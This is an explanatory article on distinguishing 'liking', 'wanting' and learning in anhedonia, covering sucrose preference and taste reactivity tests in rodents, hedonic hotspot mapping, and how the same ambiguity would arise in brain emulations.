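# Liking and wanting as separate parts of anhedonia, and how to test for each in animals and brain emulations

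## Two ways to lose interest in rewards

Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure in rewards such as food, sex and company. Psychiatrists count it among the two main symptoms of depression, alongside low mood. People with schizophrenia, addiction or Parkinson's disease can also have it. Researchers often study its biology in rats and mice, using sugar as the reward.

A rat that has learned to press a lever for a sugar solution may press much less after a change to its brain. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* (Magnard, Vachez and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which a toxin destroyed part of the supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. The rats pressed less for sucrose (table sugar) and did worse in a runway that led to tasty food. They were not clumsy, since they kept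 their balance on a rotating rod, walked at normal speed and could still press a lever in quick succession.

That leaves two main explanations. Sugar may no longer taste good to the rat, or it may taste as good as ever but no longer motivate the rat to get it. The lever count is the same in both cases. These rats still preferred sucrose to water when they didn't have to work for either, which hints that sugar still appealed to them, but how much this tells us depends on what a preference test measures.

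### Anhedonia, "liking", "wanting" and reward learning

The French psychologist Théodule Ribot defined anhedonia more than a century ago as the "inability to experience pleasure", and the definition stuck. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, argue that it is too narrow. They also point out that the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, uses the phrase "decreased interest and pleasure", which doesn't separate the drive to get a reward from the enjoyment of having it. Some researchers would still keep the word for reduced felt pleasure. In the now common broader sense, anhedonia covers a loss of "liking", a loss of "wanting", or both, so the word alone doesn't specify which of these a patient or an animal has.

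"Liking" is the brain's immediate hedonic reaction to a reward, which researchers measure through behavior. Rats and human newborns, for example, make rhythmic licking movements when sugar touches their tongues. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) explains that the quotation marks are a convention used because the reaction may or may not come with a conscious feeling. Without the marks, liking has its everyday meaning of felt pleasure. An experimenter counting a rat's tongue movements cannot ask the rat how the sugar felt, so researchers use the marks to leave open whether it felt anything.

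There is some human evidence that the two can separate. In an experiment that Berridge describes, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces for too short a time to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. Yet after happy faces they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and would pay more for it than after neutral faces, and after angry faces they did the reverse. A positive or negative reaction had evidently changed what they did without showing up in what they reported. (A skeptic could reply that a mood scale may miss a faint feeling. Still, the result makes it unsafe to treat reaction and report as one thing.)

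"Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue associated with it. The quotation marks distinguish this pull from a considered desire. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, give the example of a recovering addict who sincerely wants to stay off a drug but relapses when something associated with the drug makes them "want" it intensely.

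The third component is reward learning, the associations and predictions that an animal forms from past experience about what leads to a reward. A rat that has not learned which lever delivers sugar will not work for sugar, however much it likes the taste or would otherwise want it. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues treat impaired learning as a further form of anhedonia. When trying to tell "liking" from "wanting", it is more useful to treat impaired learning as a rival explanation to rule out before concluding that an animal has lost either.

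The components normally rise and fall together. "Wanting" dominates while an animal seeks a reward, "liking" dominates while it consumes the reward, and learning can happen throughout. Animals mostly pursue what they enjoy, so researchers long used pursuit as a measure of enjoyment.

### Wise's anhedonia hypothesis

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to receive electrical stimulation in some parts of the forebrain, and Olds was soon writing about "pleasure centers". Researchers then looked for the chemical messenger involved, and by the late 1970s the neuroscientist Roy Wise had settled on dopamine, which certain midbrain neurons release into the forebrain.

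*Dopamine and Reward* (Wise, 2008) describes the 1978 experiment that brought the word anhedonia into the debate. Wise's group trained rats to press a lever for food and then gave them pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. On the first drugged day, the rats pressed as much as usual, or nearly as much at the higher dose. After two more days of normal training, they had a second drugged session, in which they began pressing normally but gave up early. They gave up even earlier in the third and fourth drugged sessions.

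The experiment had two comparison groups. One group received no drug, but its lever stopped delivering food on test days. Those rats pressed about 200 times in the first test, then 100, 50 and 25, a decline much like that of the drugged rats. The other group received pimozide in the home cage on the first three test days and got access to the lever only after the fourth dose. These rats pressed eagerly. Among drugged rats, then, pressing declined only in those that had already eaten the food while on the drug, so neither a motor handicap nor a build-up of the drug could explain the decline. Wise inferred that the food was less enjoyable under pimozide.

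Wise proposed that the brain translates dopamine signals into "hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'" (quoted by Berridge). On this view, an animal that seeks less reward when its dopamine is blocked must be getting less pleasure. Berridge recalls that most people in the field, Berridge included, believed this in the 1980s.

Wise later described the hypothesis more cautiously, saying that it concerned the measurable effects of reward more than felt experience. This is a fair reading of the formal statement of 1982, which referred to a loss of "motivational arousal" that pleasure normally accompanies. But readers understandably took the hypothesis as a claim about pleasure, because its name included "anhedonia".

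Two sets of findings cast doubt on the pleasure hypothesis. John Salamone noted around 1990 that mildly or moderately suppressing dopamine often made animals work less for a reward without making them consume less of it. Berridge and Robinson had set out to support the hypothesis, but in 1989 they reported that rats with almost no dopamine left still reacted normally to sugar in the mouth. They proposed that dopamine drives "wanting" and that "liking" depends on something else.

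Wise still disagreed, and one of the replies raises a problem for the simplest version of the "wanting" account. In experiments that Wise cites, McFarland and Ettenberg gave rats haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, before a run down an alley to a reward. The rats ran normally that day but slowed down the next day, when the drug had worn off and they had only the memory of the drugged reward. If the drug had simply abolished motivation, they should have slowed on the first day. Wise concludes that the drug degraded the reward. The result does not show that the drug reduced pleasure, though. Wise also holds that dopamine helps to "stamp in" the association between an act and its reward, and a reward that tasted fine but left a weak trace in memory could produce the same slow run a day later.

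The modern dispute also involves two brain regions and opioid signalling, which is the action of the brain's own morphine-like chemicals on their receptors. In certain small sites, opioid signalling increases "liking" reactions to sweetness, although it can also raise "wanting". The nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives dopamine from the midbrain, contributes to both "liking" and "wanting". The ventral pallidum lies at the base of the forebrain, and damage to one small part of it can turn a rat's reaction to sugar from "liking" to disgust.

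### The sucrose preference test

The standard laboratory check for anhedonia in rodents measures their preference for sweetened water over plain water. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* traces it to an observation by Katz that chronically stressed rats drank less sweetened water. Willner and colleagues then added a bottle of plain water, which made it a test of preference. An animal now typically has free access to one bottle of water and one of 1–2% sucrose, and the score is the sucrose solution's share of everything it drinks. Using a share corrects for differences in thirst and body size. Researchers commonly read a low score as a loss of pleasure.

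The trouble is that the animal does all the work. It has to remember where the sugar is, walk over, start drinking and keep drinking. A fault at any of these steps lowers the score. Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, took the score apart by recording every lick that 25 mice made over 12 hours. They grouped the licks into visits, with a pause of at least five seconds between one visit and the next. If *n* is the number of visits to a bottle and *b* the average number of licks per visit, then

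$$\text{preference} = \frac{n_{\text{sugar}}\, b_{\text{sugar}}}{n_{\text{sugar}}\, b_{\text{sugar}} + n_{\text{water}}\, b_{\text{water}}}$$

Animals that behave very differently can therefore get the same score. A mouse that makes 80 of its 100 visits to the sugar bottle, and takes 10 licks per visit at either bottle, has a sugar preference of 80%. A mouse that splits its visits evenly, but takes 40 licks per visit at the sugar and 10 at the water, also scores 80%.

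Verharen and colleagues then fitted learning models to the sequence of visits. In the model that fitted best, a mouse begins without knowing what the bottles are worth, updates its estimate after each visit and tends to return to the bottle with the higher estimate. A "hedonia" parameter, ρ, gives the value of sugar relative to water, and a learning rate, α, sets how far one visit shifts the estimate. Another parameter, for changes in the value of the bottle not chosen, made little difference. They simulated sessions using the spread of parameter values found in real mice. After 2 hours, ρ accounted for only 8.3% of the variation between animals in the share of visits to sugar. After 12 hours it accounted for 38.7%. In sessions of up to 183 visits, learning mattered more than ρ. Many laboratories also swap the bottles partway through, and in simulations with regular swaps ρ never explained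 more than 9.9% of the variation.

This changes how we should interpret experiments with live animals. Four weeks of mild stress lowered sucrose preference in both male and female mice, but ρ fell only in the males. The females drank less overall, so they may have had too little experience of the bottles to learn the difference. Male mice that had spent four hours in a restraining tube had a normal preference even though their ρ was higher and their learning rate lower. When the researchers used light to silence neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, preference dropped only if they did so at the start of the session, before the mice had learned which bottle was which. If the silencing had reduced pleasure, it should also have lowered preference in the middle of the session.

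The model is a clear improvement on the raw score, but the name "hedonia" overstates what ρ measures, because ρ is inferred from choices. A mouse that enjoyed sugar as much as ever but felt less pull toward it could also make fewer visits, and the fitted ρ would fall. Other conditions also changed ρ in the group's own checks. It rose when they made the water bitter and fell when the mice had ordinary food available. Hunger may well alter both how good sugar tastes and how strongly it attracts the mice, and choices alone can't show how much each contributes to the change in ρ.

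Researchers still draw the stronger conclusion. *Dysregulation of Hedonic Processing in Chronic Pain* cites a fall in sucrose preference in rats or mice, with total drinking unchanged, as a sign of a specific hedonic deficit. Unchanged drinking rules out a change in thirst but not in "wanting" or learning. The review does advise caution and recommends complementary tests, including taste reactivity, in which the experimenter puts the solution straight into the animal's mouth so that the animal doesn't have to approach it.

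A normal score can be as misleading as a low one. Drinking from a nearby bottle takes little effort, so an animal can lose much of its drive to work for sugar and still score normally, as the lesioned rats at the start of this section did. Similar lesions have also given inconsistent results. Magnard and colleagues report that they reduced preference for 0.5% or 0.8% sucrose in some studies but left preference for a 2% solution intact in another. Some of the experimenters had also withheld food and water beforehand, which affects motivation, and the lesions themselves can disturb metabolism. To address the metabolic problem, one group used saccharin instead, which is sweet but has no calories, and found preference unimpaired.

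Many other tests have the same problem. A report from an expert meeting, *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, makes it a central priority to fix the mismatch between the processes researchers name and the tasks they use to measure them.

### The same ambiguity in a brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's components and causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. It might include only neurons and their connections, or also receptors and chemical messengers. No one has yet emulated a rodent brain, so what follows is inferred from living animals and from the much simpler fruit fly models that exist today.

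Suppose developers put an emulated rat in a virtual chamber with a lever that delivers sugar, and the rat presses it a few times and stops. The developers would notice the low number of presses long before they knew the cause. The emulation's dopamine signals might be too weak, which would mainly reduce "wanting". The developers might have left opioid receptors out of the ventral pallidum, which would be more likely to reduce "liking". The virtual body might never send a hunger signal. Or the developers might have fixed every connection at its scanned strength, so that the emulation couldn't learn.

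A two-bottle test would not distinguish these. An emulation that could not learn would sample unfamiliar bottles roughly at random and score near 50%, and so would one that no longer found sugar pleasant.

A wrong guess could also hide the fault. Developers who saw little lever-pressing might turn up the dopamine signals until the animal pressed at a normal rate. If the animal had lost "liking", it might then work hard for sugar it does not enjoy. It would seem to have recovered, but this would be a bad outcome if enjoyment is part of what matters morally.

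## How the taste reactivity test works

In the taste reactivity test, a pump delivers a solution, such as sugar water, into a rat's mouth, and the experimenter counts the tongue, face and paw movements that follow. Because the rat doesn't have to seek the sugar, a weak drive to get it should not lower the count.

### From the tube to the score

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes the procedure in detail. While the rat is under anesthetic, a surgeon places a thin plastic tube, or cannula, in its cheek. The flared end opens into the mouth beside the first upper molar. The tube runs up beneath the cheekbone and comes out at the top of the head, where dental cement holds it to small screws in the skull. The rat then has about a week to recover.

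On a test day the experimenter connects the tube to an infusion line, puts the rat in a transparent chamber and lets it settle for five minutes. Then 1 ml of solution flows into its mouth over one minute. A camera films close-ups of the rat's mouth and paws in a mirror under the clear floor. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, followed nearly the same procedure and filmed at 30 frames per second. Flow rates differ somewhat between laboratories, and *Dopamine-Sensitive Anterior Cingulate Cortical Glucose-Monitoring Neurons as Potential Therapeutic Targets*, for instance, reports 0.5 ml per minute.

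A scorer then watches the video in slow motion, often frame by frame, because the movements are very quick. In *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, Berridge (1991) put a gape at about 125 milliseconds, or roughly four frames at 30 frames per second, and one cycle of rhythmic tongue movement at about 160 milliseconds. The scorer in that study did not know whether the rat was hungry or full, which was a sensible precaution because gapes are judged by eye.

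Berridge and Robinson sort the movements into three classes:

- **Hedonic:** rhythmic tongue protrusions along the midline, tongue protrusions to the side, and paw licks, in which the rat holds its forepaws to its mouth and licks as if the liquid were on them.
- **Aversive:** gapes (wide openings of the mouth), chin rubs against the floor, face washing, flailing of the forelimbs, treading with the paws and moving about the chamber. Other studies add headshakes.
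- **Neutral:** rhythmic mouth movements, letting the solution drip out, and quick alternation between face washing and paw licking, which is how a rat normally grooms itself.

The neutral movements do not reliably show whether an animal likes a taste, so scorers count them in neither the hedonic nor the aversive total.

Some movements come singly and others in long runs. A rat may gape once or twice, but it can lick its paws for half a minute without a break. To stop the long runs from swamping everything else, the scorer gives one point for each 2 seconds of rhythmic tongue protrusions, or part of 2 seconds, and one point for each 5 seconds of paw licking. Sideways tongue protrusions, gapes and chin rubs earn a point each. A bout of face washing earns one point however many wipes it contains. Here is an invented minute of behavior, scored by these rules:

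| Behavior | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic tongue protrusions | Bouts of 7, 4 and 1 seconds | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 hedonic |
| Paw licks | One bout of 12 seconds | 3 hedonic |
| Sideways tongue protrusions | 3 | 3 hedonic |
| Rhythmic mouth movements | 9 seconds | Neutral |
| Gapes | 1 | 1 aversive |
| Face washing | One bout of four wipes | 1 aversive |

The rat scores 13 hedonic points and 2 aversive ones. Without the bins, 12 seconds of rhythmic protrusions at 160 milliseconds each would count as 75 movements. If the tongue kept the same rhythm during paw licking, that would add another 75, and the 3 sideways protrusions would bring the hedonic total to 153. If a drug then doubled the sideways protrusions to 6, the binned total would rise from 13 to 16, or 23%, while the raw total would rise by only 2%. The raw total would therefore lose information, because sideways protrusions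 and paw licks appear mainly with very palatable tastes, according to Murata and Berridge.

But the bins are a convention. In the 1991 study, Berridge binned only the rhythmic protrusions and counted each occurrence of the other actions. A score of 26 therefore doesn't mean twice as much "liking" as a score of 13, and totals from different studies may not be comparable. Researchers usually compare rats only with others scored by the same rules, or with themselves under another condition.

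Separate totals for hedonic and aversive reactions are also useful. Rats choose a mixture of 7% sucrose and a little bitter quinine about as often as plain 4% sucrose. The two would therefore score the same on a preference test, even though the mixture may produce more hedonic and more aversive reactions than the plain sucrose.

### From newborn babies to rats

The method began with human infants. In the early 1970s Jacob Steiner, an oral biologist in Jerusalem, described the faces newborns make when they taste something. *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* (Steiner, 1997) describes how he tested them 3 to 10 hours after birth. Water produced little more than a swallow. Sucrose made them lick or smack their lips and relax, often with a brief smile. Citric acid made them wrinkle their nose and purse their lips. Quinine made them shut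 their eyes tightly, turn down the corners of their mouth and gape. They had not yet had their first feed, so they can't have learned these faces from food.

*Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities* (1983) found that 23 newborns showed the facial features typical of a taste more often when the solution was more concentrated. The scorers did not know which solution each newborn had received.

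Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed the rat version at Rockefeller University in the mid-1970s. Grill (2014), in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren*, explains that they wanted to study rats with extensive brain damage. Such rats would not approach food, so Grill and Norgren could not use the amount they ate to measure how they responded to its taste. In healthy rats they found two stereotyped patterns. The rats licked and swallowed when given sugar, but quinine above a certain strength led to quite different movements, all of which helped get the liquid out of the mouth. Rats don't need long experience of food to respond this way. In *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups*, judges who did not know which solution was given found that licking and rhythmic mouth movements best identified sweet tastes, and gaping and head movements best identified quinine.

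Apes and monkeys make similar faces. Berridge and Robinson note that the expressions differ more from ours the more distantly a species is related to us. Rats have no smile, but they share rhythmic tongue protrusions to sugar and gapes to quinine with primates. Even the timing follows a common rule. Across primates and rodents, the duration *t* of a movement in seconds depends on the typical adult weight *w* of the species in kilograms:

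$$t \approx 0.26\, w^{0.32}$$

For a 0.3 kg rat this gives about 0.18 seconds, close to the 0.16 seconds Berridge measured. For a 70 kg human it gives about one second. Infants move at the same speed as adults of their species. The brain evidently sets the timing, because infants' smaller jaws would otherwise make them faster. Rats and humans therefore probably inherited these reactions from a common ancestor.

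A common ancestry doesn't show that the reactions measure "liking". Steiner also found different responses to different tastes in cats, chicks and a freshwater prawn. A prawn could sort useful chemicals from harmful ones with a simple reflex, and perhaps a rat could too. To tell, researchers have to find out whether the movements depend on the taste itself or on its value to the animal.

### Do the movements track value or sensation?

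Adding sugar increases hedonic reactions. In *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats*, average tongue-protrusion scores were 15, 26 and 42 for sucrose at 4%, 10% and 32%, and zero for quinine. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports the same rise, and a fall in the few aversive reactions that sucrose provoked. The test couldn't work without these results, but they are only weak evidence that it measures liking, because a more concentrated solution tastes stronger as well as more attractive.

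Different sensations can produce the same pattern of reactions. In *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015) point out that weak salt water and sugar both draw hedonic reactions, and that rats prefer both to plain water. Very strong salt water and quinine both draw aversive reactions. The two tastes in each pair are different sensations, but they are alike in whether they appeal to the rat.

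An even better method is to keep the solution the same and change the animal's state. In the 1991 study, Berridge gave rats two strengths of sucrose, the mixture of sucrose and quinine, and water. Each rat tasted them when normally fed, after 24 or 48 hours without food, and when full from either eating cereal mash for an hour or receiving sweetened milk through a stomach tube. Both ways of filling the rats reduced hedonic reactions to every sweet solution. Aversive reactions did not increase, so a full rat seems to like sugar less without finding it disgusting.

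Hunger had a weaker effect. Forty-eight hours without food raised hedonic reactions overall, but 24 hours did not. When each solution was analyzed separately, the increase was clear only for the bittersweet mixture. Reactions to pure sucrose did not change, perhaps because they were already near their maximum. *Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* warns against general claims about hunger that ignore where the rat is in its normal pattern of meals, and whether the taste is on its tongue or only expected. Berridge's results support this warning. They also suggest that an experimenter looking for an increase in "liking" should avoid a solution that already produces a near-maximal score.

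In a second experiment, Berridge let rats fill up on either sucrose or milk. Their hedonic reactions to the food they had just eaten fell further than fullness alone could explain. Fatigue in the taste system might explain some of this drop, but people report the same thing when they tire of one dish and still have an appetite for another.

Reactions to salt reverse more dramatically. Rats normally gape at a 3% salt solution, but when their bodies are short of sodium, they respond to it with hedonic reactions. The change disappears once they have enough sodium. Berridge and Robinson argue that this isn't because the salt tastes weaker, since people short of sodium find salt more intense, which should make a strong solution worse. They also cite an experiment in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. Sodium need then increased hedonic reactions to that taste, even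 though no salt was present.

Learning can turn a hedonic reaction into an aversive one. If a rat tastes sucrose and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, it later gapes at sucrose as it would at quinine. Grill recalls that the reactions to sucrose and quinine were identical. The change can also happen during the illness. *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration* reports that when rats received repeated infusions of sucrose over the 45 minutes after a lithium injection, their reactions changed from hedonic to aversive as the drug took effect.

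In 1983, Grill, Pelchat, Rozin and Jacobs paired a new sugar taste with one of three unpleasant events: lithium, a foot shock, or a dose of lactose that upset the lower gut. In a two-bottle test, all three groups of rats avoided the sugar to about the same degree, but only the lithium group gaped when it entered their mouths. The others still licked and swallowed. According to Grill, people show the same pattern. They tend to find a food distasteful after it has made them nauseous, but after it has given them cramps, they eat less of it and still call it tasty. So an animal can avoid a taste that it still "likes", and we can't detect this by measuring how much it drinks.

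Berridge and Robinson also dispute Nader and colleagues' suggestion that the reactions reflect the sensory quality of a taste. On this view, a rat that has learned to avoid sucrose has a kind of illusion that the sucrose tastes bitter. But people with a learned aversion say that the food tastes as sweet as before and that they no longer enjoy it. Hungry people rate sugar as more pleasant but no sweeter. Opioid drugs and drugs that block them change how pleasant people find food, and naloxone, one of the blockers, doesn't change how sweet it tastes. This evidence doesn't rule out illusions in rats, but the explanation would require a sensory change in rats that people in the same situations don't report.

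Wise had a different objection, that the test only measures whether the animal is swallowing or rejecting, and so adds little to other measures of consumption. The evidence against this is fairly strong. Swallowing and hedonic reactions usually go together, but one can change without the other. After damage to the central amygdala, a small region deep in the temporal lobe, sodium-starved rats neither drink more salt water nor swallow more of it when it runs into their mouths, but their reactions to it still shift from aversive to hedonic as normal. Rats that are too full to swallow any more of a rich solution also refuse it without gaping.

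Steiner reports that healthy adults' ratings of tastes and smells correlated well with ratings of their faces by two evaluators who worked blind. Patients with depression showed severely reduced accepting expressions to sweetness but still gave adequate ratings of the same taste. Depression may have weakened the hedonic reaction or only made their faces less mobile. A low hedonic score can have a motor cause, so experimenters also need to know that the animal can still make the movements.

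### Reactions without a working forebrain

The main objection to the test is that animals and infants with very little brain also react to tastes. Steiner tested newborns with anencephaly or hydranencephaly, conditions in which most of the forebrain is missing. Their facial expressions matched those of healthy newborns. Steiner concluded that the brainstem controls the expressions and called them the gustofacial reflex.

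In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren made a similar comparison among 12 intact rats, 10 decerebrate rats and 10 thalamic rats. A decerebrate rat has a cut across the upper brainstem that disconnects the forebrain from everything below. A thalamic rat keeps the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, but has lost the structures above and in front of it. The decerebrate rats did not move spontaneously except to groom. But they reacted to solutions in their mouths very much as intact rats do, with licking movements for sugar and gapes for quinine.

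If "liking" requires the forebrain, these reactions alone can't show that it is present. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* calls them "stereotypic oromotor reflexes", and a commentary in the *Ingestive Classics* series calls the tongue protrusions "reflex-like". Berridge and Robinson accept that the brainstem can produce the movements on its own, almost certainly without conscious experience, but they argue that in an intact animal the forebrain determines which pattern the brainstem produces.

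The thalamic rats support this. They rejected every taste, including sugar. Their reactions were much more abnormal than those of the decerebrate rats, even though more of their brain was intact, which is hard to explain if the brainstem works alone. Grill infers that signals from higher structures can push the brainstem toward acceptance or rejection. Drugs and small lesions confined to the forebrain can also change the balance of hedonic and aversive reactions in otherwise intact rats.

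The decerebrate rat cannot change its reaction to a taste on the basis of what it has learned. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, repeatedly paired a new taste with lithium. Intact rats came to reject the taste, but decerebrate rats went on accepting it, although they had become ill each time. Learned aversion therefore depends on connections with the forebrain, even though the gape itself does not. The cortex seems to play a part in this learned change. In the 45-minute lithium experiment, damage to the insular cortex, which receives signals from the tongue and gut, delayed the shift from hedonic to aversive reactions.

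The evidence is mixed on whether hunger changes how decerebrate rats react to taste. In the same 1978 experiment, decerebrate rats that had gone without food accepted a taste they rejected when full, so they were somewhat sensitive to their bodily state. But Kaplan and colleagues (2000), in *Food deprivation does not potentiate glucose taste reactivity responses*, found that food deprivation did not strengthen decerebrate rats' reactions to glucose, as it does in intact rats. A review by Grill and Kaplan (2002) suggests how both findings could be right. Decerebrate rats respond normally to gut signals that inhibit eating, but they don't eat more after a fast. An isolated brainstem may therefore be able to stop rejecting food when the gut is empty, but unable to make food more attractive when the body needs it. Castro and Berridge's summary, that these animals have lost the effect of hunger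 on palatability, is accurate about making food more attractive but too sweeping about rejecting it.

Learning alone isn't evidence that a mouth movement reflects pleasure, because animals can learn to modify reflexes too. Dogs learn to salivate at a bell, and Steiner notes that later researchers used the gustofacial reflex to demonstrate conditioning in newborns. But the test is meant to measure "liking", not felt pleasure. If the reaction to the same solution changes with hunger, sodium need and past illness, in the same direction as the solution's value, it is reasonable to treat the reaction as a sign of "liking". A reaction that never changes is much weaker evidence.

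Researchers can use this to check any animal with a damaged brain, by pairing a sweet taste with lithium and seeing whether the hedonic reactions turn aversive. Berridge and Robinson did this with rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, to rule out the possibility that the lesion had cut the brainstem off from forebrain control. The rats' reactions changed normally.

### Automated scoring

Murata and Berridge still scored their videos frame by frame in 2026, but other groups have begun to use software for parts of the work. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025), the program DeepLabCut tracked each rat's nose and forepaws from below while sucrose or quinine flowed into its mouth. Quinine caused more movement of both than sucrose did. This method detects aversion quickly, but it is a weaker measure of "liking", because a rat that stopped protruding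 its tongue at sugar might still move its nose and paws as much as before.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Valence Code*, analyzed the whole face in mice. The mice ran on an air-cushioned ball with their heads held still, and an infrared camera filmed them as they received sucrose, weak salt water, a bitter solution or a shock to the tail. The researchers trained a neural network on 29,100 images from 10 mice. On trials not used for training, it identified the stimulus with 93% accuracy, compared with 21% when they shuffled the data. The faces mice made in response to sucrose and weak salt water resembled each other more than they resembled the faces made in response to the bitter solution and shock. The ears, which the traditional rat scoring leaves out, were especially informative.

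The network might only have learned to recognize drinking, so Chen and colleagues put the solutions directly into some mice's mouths and found similar groupings. They also injected drugs without giving any taste. The faces came to look more like the average face for pleasant stimuli after alcohol, and more like the average face for unpleasant stimuli after lithium. This suggests that the method picks up something more general than mouth movements, but a face that reflects general mood or bodily discomfort is a less specific measure of how good the sugar is. A network could also score 100% at identifying stimuli by detecting sweetness alone, so a better test is whether its output for sucrose changes when sucrose has lost its value.

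Motor faults can mislead facial software, as they can human scorers, because a paralyzed face could easily pass for an indifferent one. *Facial Paralysis Algorithm* (2025) describes a program that infers facial paralysis from videos of awake mice, some of them filmed while sucrose, quinine or water entered their mouths. Another automated approach measures the fine timing of licks at a spout, but it requires the mouse to choose to drink.

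### Limits of the test

The test covers only taste. A rat that reacts normally to sucrose could still have lost its enjoyment of sex, play or company, and no one has an equally well-validated set of movements for measuring enjoyment of those. Researchers who call a rat "anhedonic", or free of anhedonia, from its reactions to sugar alone are assuming that it responds to other rewards in the same way.

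A one-minute infusion is also too short to show whether pleasure fades over a meal, or whether a rat enjoys fewer things over a week. Longer infusions are harder to interpret, because fatigue and a general drop in arousal can reduce the movements without any change in the taste's appeal.

The work is slow and expensive. Every animal needs surgery, and cannulas sometimes fail. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* excluded three rats for this reason. A one-minute film at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, so Murata and Berridge's tests of 25 rats with three drugs and an inactive solution come to at least 180,000. It isn't surprising that Grill, looking back after almost four decades, described taste reactivity as a method that few laboratories use. Grill also complained that researchers still write of "taste aversion" when they have measured only a drop in drinking.

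## Brain circuits that generate liking

A hedonic hotspot is a small brain site where a drug or other stimulation increases hedonic reactions to sweetness. Researchers found most known hotspots by injecting a tiny amount of a drug into a rat's brain and then running the taste reactivity test.

### How researchers find a hotspot

The rat needs tubes into its brain as well as its mouth. During surgery, the experimenter fixes a guide tube on each side of the brain, ending just above the target. On a test day, the experimenter lowers a thinner injector through each guide and releases a droplet of the drug, typically 0.2 microliters. Once the drug has had time to act, the experimenter infuses sugar into the mouth and scores the rat's reactions. On another day, the same rat gets a droplet without the drug, and the difference between the two scores is the drug's effect at that site.

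To make a map, researchers test slightly different places in different rats. They then examine each brain under a microscope to find where the injector tip was, and mark that point on a brain atlas in a color that shows how much the hedonic score rose or fell. A cluster of increases is called a hotspot, and a cluster of decreases a coldspot.

Because a droplet spreads, researchers also need to know how far from the tip the drug acted. Active neurons make a protein called Fos, so an unusually high or low number of cells containing Fos around the tip marks the area the drug affected. *The Ventral Pallidum As a Limbic Pleasure Generator* (Ho, 2010) found that drugs that silence neurons reduced Fos up to about 0.35 mm from the tip. Fos is an indirect measure, and a drug could change how neurons fire without changing Fos levels.

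These studies repeatedly use four drugs. DAMGO activates the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. Orexin is a peptide from the hypothalamus involved in hunger and arousal. Anandamide is an endocannabinoid, one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Muscimol mimics GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, and so makes neurons fire less.

### A worked case: the olfactory tubercle

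The olfactory tubercle, at the base of the forebrain, receives signals about smell and is continuous with the nucleus accumbens. Earlier work had linked its anteromedial part (toward the front and the midline) with approach to food odors, and its anterolateral part (toward the front and the side) with avoidance of odors that predict a shock. Murata and Berridge tested whether drugs in either part would change "liking".

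They aimed the injection tube at the anteromedial part in 13 rats and at the anterolateral part in another 13, one of which they excluded because its tube had missed. Each rat received DAMGO, orexin, muscimol and a drug-free injection on separate days, in an order that varied between rats. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, the rat received 1% sucrose, a solution weak enough that hedonic scores could still rise.

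| Drug | Anteromedial score, as a share of the drug-free score | Anteromedial change in points (95% confidence interval) | Anterolateral result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMGO | 173% | +2.75 to +6.95 | 61% of the drug-free score (−4.32 to −0.51 points) |
| Orexin | 183% | +2.23 to +8.85 | No significant change |
| Muscimol | 198% | +2.75 to +10.18 | No significant change |

The intervals are wide, but all three in the anteromedial part exclude zero. The percentages and interval midpoints imply a drug-free score of about 6.6 points, so the drugs added roughly 5 to 6.5 points in a minute.

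The evidence for an anterolateral coldspot is weaker. DAMGO lowered hedonic reactions there in a direct comparison with the drug-free injection, but the overall test for differences among the four treatments was not significant (p = 0.21). According to the abstract, DAMGO also increased aversive reactions at these sites, but the results section reports no significant change.

Murata and Berridge watched the rats between the injection and the sugar to check whether the drugs alone made them stick out their tongues, and saw no hedonic reactions until the sugar arrived. In the anteromedial part, DAMGO also cut the few aversive reactions to 36% of their drug-free number, and orexin cut them to 49%. This is evidence against the drugs simply making tongue movements easier to trigger, because a general boost to mouth movements should have increased aversive reactions too.

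In 12 other rats, Murata and Berridge measured Fos after injecting either DAMGO or a drug-free solution into the anteromedial part of the tubercle. The local increase extended only about 0.27 mm from the injector tip, with little or no change in the neighboring accumbens, so the drug probably acted within the tubercle. They then looked for distant effects in 22 brain regions. Fos rose in two known hotspots, in the ventral pallidum (p = 0.022) and the orbitofrontal cortex (p = 0.045), but not significantly in the accumbens hotspot. They interpret the two increases as a sign that the hotspots work as a network. This evidence is only suggestive, because 22 comparisons would produce about one result below 0.05 by chance, and neither increase remained significant after they corrected for this. The only increase that did was in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain source of dopamine that has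 more to do with "wanting".

The study tested one dose of each drug because repeated injections scar the tissue. Earlier mapping of the accumbens included a few control sites in the medial olfactory tubercle, and DAMGO had no effect on taste reactions there, so the tubercle hotspot needs replication.

### The known hotspots

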